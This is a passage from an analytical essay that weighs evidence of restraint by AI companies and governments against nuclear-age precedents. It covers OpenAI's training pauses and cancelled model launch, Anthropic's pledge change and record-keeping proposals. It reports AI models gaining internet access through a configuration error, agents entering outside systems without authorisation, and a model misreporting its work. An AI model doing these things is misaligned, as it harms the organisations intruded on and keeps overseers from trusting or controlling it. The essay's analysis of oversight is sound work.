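Several decisions by AI companies in 2026 look like restraint and can be tested in the ways this history suggests. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after it found security risks in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused training again in September, when an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* (UA.News) reports that the company resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked while it trains its frontier models.

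At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports the explanation given by Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI. She said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within the limits and permissions it had been given, and had problems with how it reported its work afterwards. The company has given up only this version and may still train new models from the same base.

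In all three cases a company limited its own training or release. OpenAI is not a state, and nobody has shown that it had a commanding lead or turned down a chance to dominate anyone, so these decisions are not examples of AI restraint as defined here. They are still useful practice for testing explanations, because the motives are as mixed as those in the nuclear cases and most of the evidence is still inside the company.

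| Possible motive | What the public record offers | Internal record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Failed tests on permissions and honesty | The pass marks, with proof that someone set them before the tests |
| Liability | OpenAI's agents had already entered outside systems without authorisation | Legal advice on the release, and when executives received it |
| Product quality | An agent that misreports its work is a poor assistant | Customer trials and sales forecasts |
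| Rivals | Pressure to release, which OpenAI resisted at least this once | Briefings on competitors' models and launch dates |
| Opinion | The decision followed widely reported incidents | Polling, and drafts of the public statement |

Safety and product quality are hard to separate as reasons for cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers would not want an agent that uses services without permission and then misleads them about what it did. A company that cared only about sales might therefore have cancelled the launch too, and would have had good reason to call it a safety decision. If the chance of such an announcement is 0.9 when safety is the real reason and 0.7 when product quality is, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so the announcement is weak evidence that safety was the real reason.

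Under the procedure set out earlier for judging statements, Jain's admission that the company's own model misleads its users deserves more weight than a general claim to care about safety. But the admission is stronger evidence that the model had these faults than of why the company acted on them.

Liability explains the training pauses much better than product quality does, because customers don't see a training run. UA.News reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. S2PMag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* adds that agents had interacted improperly with services of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, though OpenAI said that nobody's private data was stolen in the incidents it had examined. A company in that position would want to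 stop further intrusions whether it worried about the public or about lawsuits. The new limits on internet access reduce both dangers, so resuming training once they were in place is consistent with either motive.

A better test would be a company's decision to shelve a model that customers loved and that seriously endangered only people who didn't use it. If the company did this at high cost, when no lawsuit was likely and before any bad publicity, safety would be the most likely reason. The decision would be comparable to a president refusing a strike that he believes would work and go unpunished.

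In February 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's rival Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition points to rivals as the reason for not pausing, and implies that a company with a large lead would find it easier to hold back. The nuclear record only partly supports that idea. The United States had its greatest advantage in the early years and did not strike, but American leaders also grew more willing to use the bomb in Korea as their position improved. Minutes of the discussions that led to the change, and any estimates of what a pause would cost, would help show whether competition was the main reason or the easiest one to defend.

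### Evidence from governments

The best-known dispute so far over state use of AI also involved Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a conflict in late 2025 and early 2026 between the company and the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish the company and intimidate others.

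Here a government contested limits on its use of AI, which is some evidence that it won't hold back later. But governments like to keep options they don't mean to use. The United States has always resisted a legal ban on using nuclear weapons first, yet it has not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Suppose a government that would later dominate others contests such limits nine times in ten, and one that would later hold back contests them seven times in ten. The likelihood ratio is again about 1.3, this time against restraint.

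The military record is similar. Patell and Guest note that American administrations have claimed the right to use force without approval from Congress in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A 2014 bill, which did not pass, would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict. It defined one as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack carried out by AI in an afternoon. The defence bill for 2026 did call for a committee to draw up guardrails against the misuse of advanced AI, but setting up a committee is easy, and a government might do it whatever its intentions.

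Some American writers argue that holding back serves the national interest. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* says that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. If leaders shared this view, they would have less reason to seek domination, but the essay is not evidence that they do.

Patell and Guest explain why a state's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with a commanding lead. A government may be careful only because rivals can still punish it, and a commanding lead would remove that threat. Intentions can also change, because power may alter the people who have it or new people may take office, as when Eisenhower replaced Truman during the Korean War.

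Even an expensive gesture may be weak evidence of peaceful intent. Suppose a government spends heavily to show that it means no harm, and can't get the money back. A government that does mean harm has at least as much reason to pay, since it also wants to avoid an attack before its AI is ready and has more to gain from avoiding one. If a peaceful government would pay eight times in ten and an aggressive one nine times in ten, the payment is slight evidence of aggression (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89).

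Patell and Guest think a better signal would be something the state loses only if it breaks its word. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked its rivals. They admit that this lies far outside normal policy and that a state with a powerful enough AI might take the chips back. But a forecaster would learn more from such an arrangement than from speeches, because an aggressive government would have good reason to refuse it.

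### Records of AI decisions worth keeping

Historians of the nuclear age depend on papers that officials happened to write, keep and release. Governments and companies could do better with AI if they decided now what to record. The gaps in the nuclear archive suggest what would be most useful:

- **Standards set in advance.** A dated record of what a model must do to pass a test, and of any later proposal to relax the standard.
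- **Options that never reached the top.** Johnson's generals had a detailed nuclear plan for Khe Sanh before he knew of it. Staff studies and requests that aides turned away should be kept as well as the leader's decision.
- **Reasons and dissent.** Each adviser's view, written separately and before the group has agreed on an explanation for the public.
- **Conditions for changing course.** What would have led the decision maker to choose differently, stated at the time.
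- **The system itself.** The version of the model, its instructions, the test logs, and any advice it gave to the people making the decision.

Because governments can use AI continuously, an agency would need to keep a running log as well as the minutes of a few dramatic meetings. The log would record what the agency uses AI for, what its staff asked to do with it, and what somebody refused. The refusals matter most for studying restraint, and they are the easiest records to lose.

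Secrecy will be a serious obstacle. Patell and Guest say that the Pentagon might put new weapons derived from AI into special access programmes, which protect its most sensitive secrets. For some of these, the defense secretary can limit reporting to a handful of legislators and staff. An archive that the agency doesn't control could hold a second copy of the records, sealed for a fixed number of years. This would protect them from quiet destruction and from a reviewer who wanted to spare the agency embarrassment. Researchers could publish their predictions before the records were opened.

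With better records, finding no refused proposal would be stronger evidence that none was ever made. In the earlier example, a researcher who searched and found nothing had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1 in favour of "never proposed". Suppose a log captured 95 percent of refused requests, the archive kept 95 percent of the entries and the government eventually released 90 percent of those. The researcher would then have an 81 percent chance of seeing a refused request, and finding nothing would give a ratio of about 5.3 to 1. This assumes that officials don't respond to the log by making their most sensitive requests by telephone, though Cheney's habit of leaving few papers suggests some of them would.
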